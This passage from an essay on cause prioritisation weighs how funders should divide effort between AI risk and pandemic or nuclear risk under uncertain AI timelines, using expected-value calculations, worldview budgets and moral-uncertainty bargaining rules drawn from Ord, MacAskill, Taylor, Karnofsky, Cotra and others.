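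The comparison is much closer once it includes other new technologies. Besides engineered pandemics, Ord gives unforeseen man-made risks 1 in 30 over the century and other man-made risks 1 in 50. McAleese combines all three into about 8%, not far below Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence comes first and is aligned, it might protect people from these other dangers, which they would otherwise have to survive without its help. But McAleese argues that hurrying also leaves less time to make AI safe, which could cancel the benefit. It would be better to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

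Spread evenly over a century, that 8% comes to about 0.09% a year. On McAleese's numbers, a year's delay would still lower total risk, because a year of research would remove about eleven times as much risk as the year added. This result depends mostly on the guess that a year of research removes a full percentage point of risk. If it removed less than about a tenth of a point, delay would raise total risk. McAleese expects many alignment experiments to need AI models similar to the dangerous ones, which a strict ban might prevent anyone from building. In a financial collapse, safety researchers might lose their funding along with everyone else. A year of delay could therefore be worth much less in some halts than in others, but McAleese uses a single rate for all of them.

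Nick Bostrom reaches a more impatient conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), largely because he asks what would be best for people alive now. They will all die eventually without radically better medicine, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a young adult. If the only choice is between building it at once and never building it, building it raises that person's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, many of his calculations favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

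On this view, the main harm of a halt is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, which is more than twenty times Ord's estimate of the annual risk from engineered pandemics. Better pandemic defence would therefore hardly change Bostrom's answer. It matters much more to someone who cares about future generations, because ageing, unlike an engineered pandemic, does not threaten humanity's survival.

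Forethought's note on leverage contains the most direct estimates of how other catastrophes depend on AI timelines. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Mia Taylor each estimated the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over roughly the next century, assuming that AI does not take over and that no tiny group seizes control of the world.

| Fully automated AI research arrives by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
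|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 2035 | 96% | 97% |
| 2045 | 95% | 95.5% |

Moving the date from 2027 to 2045 raises Taylor's estimate of the risk by two percentage points and MacAskill's by three. The increase averages 0.11 to 0.17 points a year, three to five times Ord's rate for engineered pandemics. Their category is wider than Ord's, as it includes war, as well as disasters that leave survivors but make the long-run future worse. Taylor thought more time would allow better defences against biological weapons, but would also let dangerous capabilities spread and make a war between great powers more likely.

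Taylor calls the numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill notes that they make little difference to the overall calculation. Both warn that they might have ranked the timelines differently on another day. The estimates assume that automated AI research arrives by 2045 at the latest, so they cannot be used to predict the effect of a fifty-year ban. They are useful mainly as a sign that two people who have thought about the question expect an 18-year delay to add a few percentage points of risk, rather than 0.1 or 20.

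### Whether other risks would dominate

Pandemics and nuclear war would dominate existential risk in a halted world only if the halt were extremely reliable. Suppose a 20-year ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, through cheating or because a government withdraws. It then has an 18% chance of failing before it ends. If we use Ord's 20% chance of existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives, the risk from the ban failing is 3.6%. This is more than the 2.7% from engineered pandemics on the worse of the two rising paths, and five times the 0.68% at Ord's constant rate.

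AI would contribute less than those pandemics only if the ban's annual chance of failure were below about 0.7% on the worse path, or below 0.17% at the constant rate. Few agreements between rivals are so dependable. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, lasted only 15 years. If researchers used the halt well, though, AI might become much safer. If its chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival were 5% instead of 20%, AI would contribute only 0.9% under the same unreliable ban.

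AI risk also remains when the halt ends on schedule. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which chips become so cheap and powerful during a delay that many groups can build superintelligence, including some that cannot afford safety teams. A treaty that limits chip production might prevent this, but a halt caused by financial collapse would not. A technical plateau could end suddenly with one new idea, when there is already plenty of computing power to exploit it. Safety researchers would therefore still have a lot to do during a halt, though less of it would be urgent.

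The main non-AI risk also depends on why AI development stops. If the cause is sabotage, war is the obvious concern. If progress plateaus, more people will have access to biological knowledge, with no treaty to bring governments together. Under an agreed halt, the inspectors and the habit of cooperation might also help with biological weapons, but if the agreement collapsed, AI risk and great-power conflict could return at the same time. Because the risks differ in these ways, a funder cannot prepare for all of them by adding up Ord's non-AI estimates.

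### What this means for people who campaign for a pause

Many people who want a pause expect transformative AI very soon if nobody intervenes. If someone's technical forecast gives only a 10% chance that it arrives after 2040, adding a 30% chance of a halt that lasts beyond 2040 raises that figure to 37%. Work on non-AI risks therefore matters more when the campaign for a pause is more likely to succeed. A campaigner can reasonably believe that AI will arrive in 2029, leaving pandemic work little time to help, or that a long treaty is quite likely, but it is hard to believe both.

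Work on pandemic and nuclear risks could also make an AI pause easier to maintain. McAleese points out that war and worsening relations make it harder for countries to coordinate on AI, and that lowering other risks would let humanity delay AI more safely if it needed the time. Yudkowsky once wanted to build AI quickly because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world first. People could make the same argument about engineered pandemics today, but good defences would weaken it.

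This does not require the campaigners to change jobs. Someone with a talent for treaty negotiation may do the most good by working on the treaty while others in the community prepare for its success. The case for preparing also depends on how long a pause the campaigners have in mind. A two-year pause adds about 0.07% to the accumulated pandemic risk at Ord's rate, which hardly justifies moving money between fields. With a halt to 2050, people would need defences for more than two decades and would have that time to build them.

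## Dividing effort with a single expected-value calculation

A funder can treat AI timelines like any other uncertain fact and calculate each project's expected value. This means multiplying the probability of each timeline by the project's leverage on it, or the good each unit of work does, and adding the results. Suppose transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving before 2040, and a unit of work on AI risk does three units of good if it arrives by then and none otherwise. The expected value of that work, *A*, is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Suppose a unit of work on non-AI risks does one unit of good if AI arrives later or never, and none otherwise. Its expected value, *B*, is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. AI work is then seven times as valuable, although AI is only a little over twice as likely to arrive before 2040 as not.

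### How returns determine the split

With constant returns, the whole budget should go to AI risk, as in the first section's example. In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) made the same argument about ordinary charity, especially for gifts that are small relative to the cause. *Philanthropic diversification* describes an exception for very large gifts and very small charities, where the value of further money may fall so far that another option becomes better.

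Logarithmic returns are a common way to model this fall. Each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, so the thousandth dollar achieves a tenth as much as the hundredth. If a share *x* of the budget goes to AI risk, the total good is

*A* ln(*x*) + *B* ln(1 − *x*)

This is highest when the last dollar achieves the same in both places, which happens at

*x* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

With logarithmic returns, the AI share in the example is 2.1 / 2.4 = 87.5%. If good grows with the square root of spending instead, returns diminish more slowly, and the AI share is *A*² / (*A*² + *B*²) = 98%. This change cuts the hedge from an eighth of the budget to a fiftieth, so the shape of the returns can matter as much as the timeline.

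Logarithmic returns are plausible for research. In *Part 4*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts them for any field made up of many different one-off problems, and cites drug approvals and the history of research as evidence. They are also plausible for a single problem of unknown difficulty. If a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 years of work as between 100 and 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of solving it. But buying protective masks for hospital staff probably has nearly constant returns until everyone has one.

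The 87.5% applies to all funders' money together. Suppose, with invented figures, that others already spend $90 million on AI risk and $10 million on non-AI risks, and a new funder has $10 million. The best division of the combined $110 million is $96.25 million for AI risk and $13.75 million for non-AI risks, so the new funder should give $6.25 million to AI risk and $3.75 million to non-AI risks. If the others had spent $95 million and $5 million, the new funder should give $8.75 million to non-AI risks. A donor with only $1 million should give all of it to non-AI risks in both cases.

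Moderate mistakes in the split do little harm. In the original example with logarithmic returns, putting 75% or 95% into AI risk instead of 87.5% does about as much harm as losing 5% of the budget. An even split does about as much harm as losing 27%.

### Work that is useful on both timelines

The assumption that non-AI work achieves nothing if AI comes early is too pessimistic, because an early-warning system for outbreaks could stop a pandemic in 2031 even if transformative AI arrives in 2035. If non-AI work does half as much good when AI comes early as when it comes late, *B* rises from 0.3 to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. The table shows the share of the budget that should go to AI risk under each assumption.

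| Chance of transformative AI before 2040 | Other work useful only in late worlds: logarithmic | Same: square root | Other work half as useful in early worlds: logarithmic | Same: square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 67% | 80% |
| 70% | 87.5% | 98% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% | 83% | 96% |

With logarithmic returns and a 70% chance of early AI, the non-AI share almost doubles, from 12.5% to 24%. It also becomes less sensitive to the timeline forecast. Raising the chance of early AI from 70% to 90% cuts the non-AI share from 12.5% to under 4% in the first case, but only from 24% to 17% in the second. If a project did equal good on every timeline, its value would not depend on the forecast, so there would be no need to call it a hedge.

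AI work can also be useful in late worlds. If it does one unit of good there, *A* rises to 2.4 and the AI share goes from 76% to 79%.

### Early and late AI in 2015

The threefold leverage in the example is invented, and real estimates vary widely. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the numbers needed to compare safety work that prepared for AI arriving within 20 years with safety work that prepared for AI arriving in the five decades after that.

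With logarithmic returns, the value of extra work on a problem is inversely proportional to all the work that people will do on it before they need a solution. If AI comes early, people will have had less time to work on safety, so each extra year of work is worth more. The researchers' median guess was that safety would receive ten times as much work in total if AI came late. They also thought early AI 0.22 times as likely as late AI, and today's work about 1.5 times as relevant to it. Multiplying these gives

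0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so work for early AI comes out about three times as valuable.

This calculation ignores the possibility that work done today attracts more people to the field. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite extreme, in which the field grows exponentially and a 1% boost today leaves it 1% larger permanently. The value of extra work then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median guess was that they had done three times as much for late AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two models and weakly concluded that early AI deserved more attention.

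Each median came from only five to eight people, and their guesses varied widely. Guesses about the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first model favours work for late AI by about 8 to 1 if every input takes its lowest guess, and work for early AI by about 150 to 1 if every input takes its highest. The medians don't reflect most of this disagreement, so the threefold advantage is weak evidence.

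Uncertainty about what other funders will do can raise a project's value. With logarithmic returns, one should average the value of extra work across the possible funding levels, not calculate it at the average level. Suppose pandemic research is equally likely to receive $10 million or $100 million from others. The average is $55 million, but an extra dollar is worth as much in expectation as it would be in a field with about $18 million, because it does much more good if others give only $10 million. A funder who fears that colleagues will abandon pandemic work as their timelines shorten therefore has an extra reason to stay.

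### MacAskill and Taylor's model

In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor also estimate how much good AI work would do in each of the three scenarios from the previous section, with fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each scenario is, and distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future:

- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover
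- trajectory impact = improvement in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover does less good if the survivors will live under a permanent dictatorship, and preventing a dictatorship does less good if AI is likely to take over anyway. People who argue for putting more effort into scenarios where AI arrives early, because takeover is more likely in them, are considering only part of the first product.

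MacAskill and Taylor estimated the value of a future without takeover as the chance that it turns out close to the best possible. They multiplied four probabilities. Three appear below, and the previous section gives the fourth, the chance of avoiding other catastrophes. "Extreme concentration of power" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
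|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They avoid serious mistakes in reflecting on their values or bargaining with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of a future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

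(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. This does not change the ranking.)

MacAskill and Taylor both rate the 2035 scenario highest, and Taylor's estimates about power help explain why. If AI research is automated by 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all other countries, and China 10%. Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 22% if the United States gains that advantage and 50% if China does, for a combined risk of about 24%. If automation comes by 2045 instead, the risk if the United States gains the advantage falls to 7%, because slower progress gives institutions time to prevent a coup, but China's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 50%. MacAskill and Taylor had expected the latest scenarios to look best until they considered China's growing influence.

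MacAskill's totals are between a fifth and a third of Taylor's, but only the ratios between timelines matter for dividing effort. Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. If the two scenarios are equally likely, someone should focus on 2027 only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that scenario than in 2035 on Taylor's numbers, or 54% more on MacAskill's.

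MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can plausibly focus on short timelines, where skilled people are scarcer than money. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, whereas by 2035 new organisations could grow, train staff and perhaps hire AI workers in large numbers. The effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on existential risk, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight years of that would multiply its resources by between two and six. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, they tentatively recommend focusing on about 2045, since takeover is less likely on longer timelines.

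The advice to funders seems stronger now than when Forethought published it in January. The end of 2027 is about thirteen months away, and a new project can easily spend half of that hiring. A researcher inside an AI company could still change how the company trains its next model.

### Greenblatt's case for short timelines, and Ord's reply

In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of the essay but gives three reasons why he thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. First, work has more leverage if AI comes early, partly because the world will have changed less and people can plan for it in detail, and partly because the danger is greater. Second, he thinks short timelines are quite likely, with about even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Third, work aimed at early AI is usually still useful if AI comes late,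 while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early.

In the formula, the last point adds late-world value to *A*. Forethought partly agrees, since researchers who prepare for early AI can turn to other problems if it does not come. But one reader doubted that such work does little harm if timelines are longer, because companies such as Anthropic have used the expectation of early AI to justify building frontier AI themselves.

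Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early AI, but suspects that AI specialists already put too much effort into this relative to work that takes five years or more. Ord isn't certain, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Another reader thought the specialists were also badly prepared for early AI, because too many of them were trying to solve alignment and too few were trying to slow AI down.

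Ord nearly decided against writing *The Precipice* because AI might arrive too soon for the book to matter. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect and that transformative AI has roughly a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so another book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. It would still be far better than a quick project if it would otherwise have had ten times the impact.

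A simple example shows how much the two men's probabilities matter. Suppose a quick project does three units of good if AI arrives within five years and one unit if it doesn't, while a five-year project does nothing if AI arrives first. With Ord's 20%, the quick project has an expected value of 1.4, so the slow one is better if it does more than 1.75 units of good in the remaining worlds. With Greenblatt's 50%, it must do more than four. (Greenblatt's figure is for automated AI research, which may come some time before transformative AI, so it probably overstates the gap.)

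Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. If so, some slow projects pass even the higher test. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. That guess seems fairly plausible for someone with a rare chance to found a research field, but much less so for a student choosing between two ordinary jobs.

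Diminishing returns make the disagreement smaller than it looks. Greenblatt says that *most* people should focus on short timelines, and in the example at the start of this section, 87.5% of effort should go to them. If 95% of specialists already do this, the next one should probably focus on longer timelines, even if Greenblatt is right about leverage. Nobody has good figures for the current division, so this remains unsettled. Greenblatt also takes seriously the possibility that much more effort should go into improving the future in ways other than preventing a takeover. Such work may have more leverage if AI comes late.

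### What changes for pandemics and nuclear war

Forethought, Greenblatt and Ord all discuss how to make AI go well. Several of their arguments weaken or reverse when applied to non-AI risks.

Greenblatt's point about transfer is much weaker when applied across different risks. A method for catching a deceptive AI in 2028 may well help researchers catch another in 2045, but it won't stop a pandemic. Some researchers could move between fields, though they would need to learn biology or arms control first. A funder who pays only for AI work therefore gets little protection against pandemics.

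Worlds without transformative AI also matter more. Cotton-Barratt left out the possibility that AI would take longer than about 70 years, because current safety work would matter less in that case. For someone working on nuclear war, these may be among the most valuable worlds to prepare for, since humanity would have to live with nuclear weapons all that time.

A high risk of AI takeover raises the leverage of AI work but lowers the value of preventing other catastrophes, because humanity has to survive every risk. Adam Elga and colleagues give an extreme example in which people face two catastrophes, with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first chance to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, whereas raising the second to 80% gives 3.2%. When they asked people to divide a budget among several such risks, people spread it too evenly and spent too little on the worst ones.

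With more realistic numbers, the effect is often small. If AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and pandemics 3%, removing a percentage point of AI risk adds 0.97 points to the overall chance of survival, and removing a point of pandemic risk adds 0.90. The gap widens as AI risk rises, as the formula in the first section implies.

Forethought's numbers allow a rough estimate of how the value of non-AI work changes with the timeline, though MacAskill and Taylor did not use them for this. One can raise their chance of avoiding other catastrophes to 100% and see how much the value of the future rises. On Taylor's numbers, the gain is 1.8 times as large in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and 1.3 times as large in the 2045 scenario. On MacAskill's, it is about three times as large in both later scenarios. The true ratios should be somewhat higher, because takeover is also less likely on longer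 timelines, but the estimates are guesses. The calculation also assumes that funders can remove the same fraction of the risk in each scenario. The assumption above that non-AI work is half as useful if AI comes early implies a ratio of two, which is within this range.

This gives some support to non-AI work as a hedge against late AI, but much less to the idea that such work is worthless if AI comes early. It also doesn't settle how large *A* is relative to *B*. A funder has to estimate separately how much risk a million dollars would remove in each field, and the answer may be very different for a new biosecurity laboratory than for another grant to a crowded part of arms control.

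Personal leverage can differ even more. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a blog post by someone who expects a disastrous AI race, recommends working on less likely futures that one can actually affect. Its writer therefore attended a weekend event about biological risk, which made up only a few percentage points of the writer's expected future. If AI accounts for 95% of that future and biological risk for 5%, the event makes sense only if the writer can do more than 19 times as much about biological risk as about AI. That is quite possible for someone who can do almost nothing about AI. The writer found less scope to help than expected, but still thought it had been worth checking.

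### Aversion to risk

People sometimes want a larger hedge than this calculation implies because they dislike risk. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst outcomes for the world from wanting to avoid achieving nothing oneself. It also considers dislike of ambiguity, where the probabilities are unclear. These attitudes affect the budget differently.

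People who want to avoid achieving nothing have a reason to split their effort. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a donor choosing between two charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving to both might cut the chance of achieving nothing to 25%. But they argue that a preference for avoiding that outcome conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better.

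They show the conflict with a coin toss. If the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 after heads and 0 after tails. One project adds 10 either way, bringing the total to 20 after heads or 10 after tails. The other adds nothing after heads and slightly more than 20 after tails, bringing the total to 10 or slightly more than 20. Both projects leave a 50% chance of ending up at 10, but the second has a slightly better alternative. The second is therefore better for the world, but a donor who hates achieving nothing will still choose the first.

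This preference can also make a group do worse. In another of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does slight harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects succeed in opposite circumstances, so if both people take the risk, they are certain to save four lives in total without doing the harm. If each insists on personally saving someone, both choose the safe project, and they still save four lives but also do the harm. Two funders could face the same choice over AI timelines. If one specialises in early AI and the other in late AI, one of them may achieve very little, but they can avoid each having to learn both fields.

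Aversion to bad outcomes for the world gives no such general reason to split effort. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues against the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends some kinds of risk aversion as rational. Snowden thinks people may avoid risk when choosing for themselves but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others, though in practice there can be other reasons to support several charities.

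Even if Snowden is wrong, this kind of risk aversion could shrink the hedge. On a model like Buchak's, a cautious funder might square the probability of getting the better of two outcomes. Suppose the outcome is worse if AI comes early, as it may be if fast progress makes takeover more likely. The 30% chance of a late world then counts as 9%, and the 70% chance of an early world counts as 91%. In the first example with logarithmic returns, the AI share rises from 87.5% to 97%. If late worlds are worse instead, the 70% chance of early AI counts as 49%, and the AI share falls to 74%. Funders this cautious should direct more money towards whichever timeline they think is more dangerous, and most people who expect early AI think early arrival is the more dangerous one.

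### Aversion to ambiguity

Dislike of ambiguity is a better reason to hedge against a mistaken timeline. Raising the probability of early AI lowers the probability of late AI by the same amount, so a mixed budget can protect the funder against being wrong in either direction.

In the first section's table, where returns were constant, a budget spent entirely on AI risk did 10 units of good if transformative AI came before 2040 and 1 unit otherwise. A budget spent entirely on non-AI risks did 1 unit in the first case and 12 in the second. Suppose the funder can say only that the chance of arrival by 2040 is between 50% and 75%.

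| Budget | Expected good at 50% | Expected good at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| All to AI risk | 5.5 | 7.75 |
| 55% to AI risk, 45% to other risks | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| All to non-AI risks | 6.5 | 3.75 |

A funder who judges each budget by the least favourable probability should choose the mixed one, which does 5.95 units of expected good whatever the timeline. But that is only slightly more than the 5.5 units guaranteed by putting everything into AI risk, and the mixed budget gives up 1.8 units if the chance of early AI is 75%. A less cautious funder might take a weighted average of the best and worst results for each budget. If the best result gets more than a fifth of the weight, the whole budget should again go to AI risk. With these numbers, only strong ambiguity aversion justifies a hedge. Greaves and colleagues also find that groups of people who dislike ambiguity about their own contributions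 can get worse results than they could have achieved together.

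## Dividing effort into separate worldview budgets

The calculation in the previous section needs one probability for each timeline and one estimate of leverage. A funder who does not trust any single set of numbers can instead give people with different assumptions each a share of the money to spend. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), called this worldview diversification. *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The set can mix beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty. Karnofsky's main examples were whether chickens matter morally and whether most of a donor's impact is on the distant future. They did not include AI timelines, so applying the idea to timelines extends it.

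### Karnofsky's case for several budgets

Karnofsky's uncertainty about which worldview to favour was unusually deep. He thought his preference might change if he found new evidence, or if he simply reasoned better about the evidence he had. For each worldview, some intelligent people knew the arguments and still rejected it.

He also expected strongly diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed that giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Ten times that sum does 10 units of good if it all goes to the best worldview, but 5 + 9 = 14 if each worldview gets a tenth. Concentrating the money does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

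This is still an expected-value calculation and doesn't require separate budgets. On the same curve, the funder from the previous section, whose AI work was seven times as valuable as other work, would put 94% into AI risk and 6% into other risks. Karnofsky's other arguments give more support for truly separate budgets.

One argument for separate budgets is about fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before learning which of them would have it (philosophers call this a veil of ignorance), they might agree that anyone who ends up very rich will put some money into everyone's favourite causes. On Karnofsky's curve, a rich person who gives their own cause only a tenth of the money still achieves half of what they could have achieved there, and everyone else gains a great deal.

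Another argument is that a foundation with specialists in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if it changes its mind. Karnofsky thought it very possible that a different worldview would look much stronger to him in ten years. He saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three others who knew enough to give feedback, and rapidly falling benefits from adding more. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2035, for example, a foundation that kept a small biosecurity team could increase its grants at once, while one that closed the team would have to recruit first.

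Karnofsky recommended diversification only for large funders. He did not think it made sense for someone who gives $100,000 a year, or for someone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Separate agents or uncertain beliefs

By 2018 Karnofsky planned to divide Open Philanthropy's money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. The main worldviews were a long-termist one, where the standard is a grant's effect on civilisation's long-run prospects, and two near-termist ones, one that includes only humans and one that also includes animals. He thought the long-termist share would probably exceed half, and that about 10% would go to straightforward charity.

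Karnofsky could set the shares in two ways, depending on how he understood the worldviews' disagreement. He could treat them as separate agents with different goals who bargain over the money, or as beliefs with probabilities that belong in one calculation. He saw a serious problem with the single calculation, which is that the answer depends on the unit of value and the funder has no basis for choosing one. Suppose a funder gives even odds to two views, one on which a chicken counts for 1% of a human and one on which it counts for nothing. If the funder measures value in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and chickens get most of the money because a dollar can help so many of them. But a human measured in chicken lives is worth 100 on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and humans get the money.

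He also worried that the calculation begs the question against people who distrust it. Someone might reject long-termism because it relies on speculative probabilities. Assigning a speculative probability to that person's view and multiplying does not take the objection seriously.

If the worldviews are treated as agents, they can make deals. In Karnofsky's example, the long-termist bucket gets extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing turns out to be above some level, and the near-termist buckets get extra if it turns out to be low. He expected to compromise between this model and a single calculation across worldviews, so that a worldview that would win the single calculation gets more money but not all of it.

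### Whether an AI timeline is a worldview

The arrival date of transformative AI is a question of fact, which is a strong reason to weigh the possible dates in a single calculation. The problem with chickens does not arise, because people who expect AI in 2029 and people who expect it in 2060 can agree on how much it matters to prevent a pandemic in 2045. The fairness argument is also much weaker. People with different values might want a guarantee that some money will serve each of them, but people who disagree only about a date should want the money to go wherever it will do the most good.

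Separate budgets can also make spending less effective. With a 70% chance of early AI, threefold leverage and logarithmic returns, the previous section's funder should put 87.5% of the money into AI risk. Dividing it 70/30 to match the probabilities is as bad as losing 8% of the budget. The equivalent loss is 18% if the good done grows with the square root of spending, and 26% if returns are constant.

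Those losses assume that the funder's numbers are right. Separate budgets limit the loss if those numbers are wrong. Suppose late arrival has a 60% chance and AI work has no extra leverage. With logarithmic returns, the ideal AI share is then 40%. The 70/30 split is as bad as losing 17% of the budget, while the 87.5% split is as bad as losing 47%.

A defender of the single calculation can reply that the funder should include both sets of numbers and weight them. This is correct in principle, and the calculation recommends exactly a 70/30 split if the second set deserves 58% of the weight. But nobody knows how to justify 58% instead of 20%. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential report on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, discussed such disagreements in her *AMA* (2021), an online question session. She said that people can often settle disputes about a fact or a model's structure, but that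 most large and persistent disagreements about timelines come from different intuitions about how much weight to give each consideration. These intuitions can be tangled up with dozens of other background assumptions. Together they are close to what Karnofsky meant by a worldview, even though the question is about a date.

A confident view can also dominate the expected-value calculation. Suppose a funder puts only a 10% chance on a forecaster being right that AI will come very soon, and the forecaster says that work on it now would then do 100 times as much good as other work does in the remaining 90% of cases. With logarithmic returns, the forecaster's preferred work gets 92% of the budget. That split is correct if the forecaster is right about the stakes, but the funder mostly distrusts the forecaster, who supplied the figure of 100 as well as the date.

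Finally, institutions need stable commitments. In his 2018 plan, Karnofsky favoured fairly steady budgets because they let specialists plan ahead and because comparing every grant with those in other fields is impractical. A separate budget that the funder reviews every three years would protect a pandemic programme from most swings in forecasters' median AI timelines.

These arguments make a stronger case for a minimum budget for work that assumes late AI than for dividing all the money in proportion to each worldview's probability. The funder can still use a calculation to allocate the money above that minimum, where a mistake does less damage.

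### Cotra's answer about timeline budgets

In the same question session, a reader asked Cotra whether Open Philanthropy divided its money further within its three worldviews, for example between short and long AI timelines. She answered that it had no firmly articulated divisions beyond those three. She added that the amount of money grants got within a worldview could depend on differences that were hard to quantify, such as how soon anyone would learn whether the grants had worked and how easily the people involved could fool themselves. The reader asked whether this was an implicit form of diversification.

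Open Philanthropy instead treated timelines as a fact to investigate. Kokotajlo, whose median was then about 2032, doubted that even moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 would matter much, because people mostly choose work for other reasons. Cotra thought the difference mattered a lot and would change the foundation's priorities. Her own median was about 2055, so in 2021 the hedge would have been a separate budget for short timelines. Given AI progress since then, it would probably have been a good one. Today such a budget would mostly protect work that matters if AI arrives late.

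### Bargaining, voting and ownership

Philosophers have developed several ways to divide resources between views without putting the views on a common scale. They designed these methods for moral uncertainty, so applying them to timelines means imagining a representative of each timeline who argues for the work they prefer.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a rule from the mathematician John Nash. Each view scores every possible budget. One then subtracts what the view would get if the bargaining failed, raises the result to the power of the funder's credence in the view (the probability it deserves), and multiplies across views:

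(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

The best budget is the one with the highest product. If returns are constant and failure would leave each view with the worst available result, a funder with credences of 70% and 30% should divide the money 70/30. Threefold leverage doesn't change this split, because it multiplies every budget's product by the same amount.

The rule also tends to favour compromises. Suppose an AI project scores 1 on the short-timeline view and 0 on the long-timeline view, a nuclear project scores 0 and 1, and a project that is useful either way scores 0.7 on both. Nash's rule selects the compromise project for any credence between 30% and 70%. A single expected-value calculation, with 60% credence in short timelines and three times the leverage if short timelines are right, would select the AI project, by 1.8 to 1.54.

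Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found two faults in the rule. One is that, with constant returns, it rates dividing the money 70/30 and tossing a weighted coin to decide where all of it goes as equally good. Most people who want to split a budget would not be happy with the coin toss.

The other fault is that the rule's result depends on whether one takes decisions separately or together. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory, under which mainly the donation matters, and a common-sense theory, under which mainly the killing matters. If she takes the decisions separately, the rule has her toss a fair coin for each. If she takes them together, she doesn't kill and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, so she follows each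 theory on the decision that matters more under it. A funder who sets one year's budget at a time could miss good compromises in the same way.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt at first tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was worse than at least one version of maximising expected value. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, leaves the question open.

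A moral parliament replaces the formula with negotiation and a vote. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) tentatively prefer a version in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so a 51% majority can't ignore everyone else. Without a deal, short-timeline delegates with 70% of the seats would have a 70% chance of controlling the whole budget. If returns diminish, both sides should prefer a guaranteed 70/30 split to this gamble, so they have a reason to agree on it.

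Newberry and Ord also explain why it is risky to follow only the most credible theory. Someone 90% sure of utilitarianism might divide that equally between ten versions of it, at 9% each, and so end up following a rival theory with 10%. The same could happen to a funder who gives 15% credence to each of five similar short-timeline forecasters and 25% to one who expects AI in 2060.

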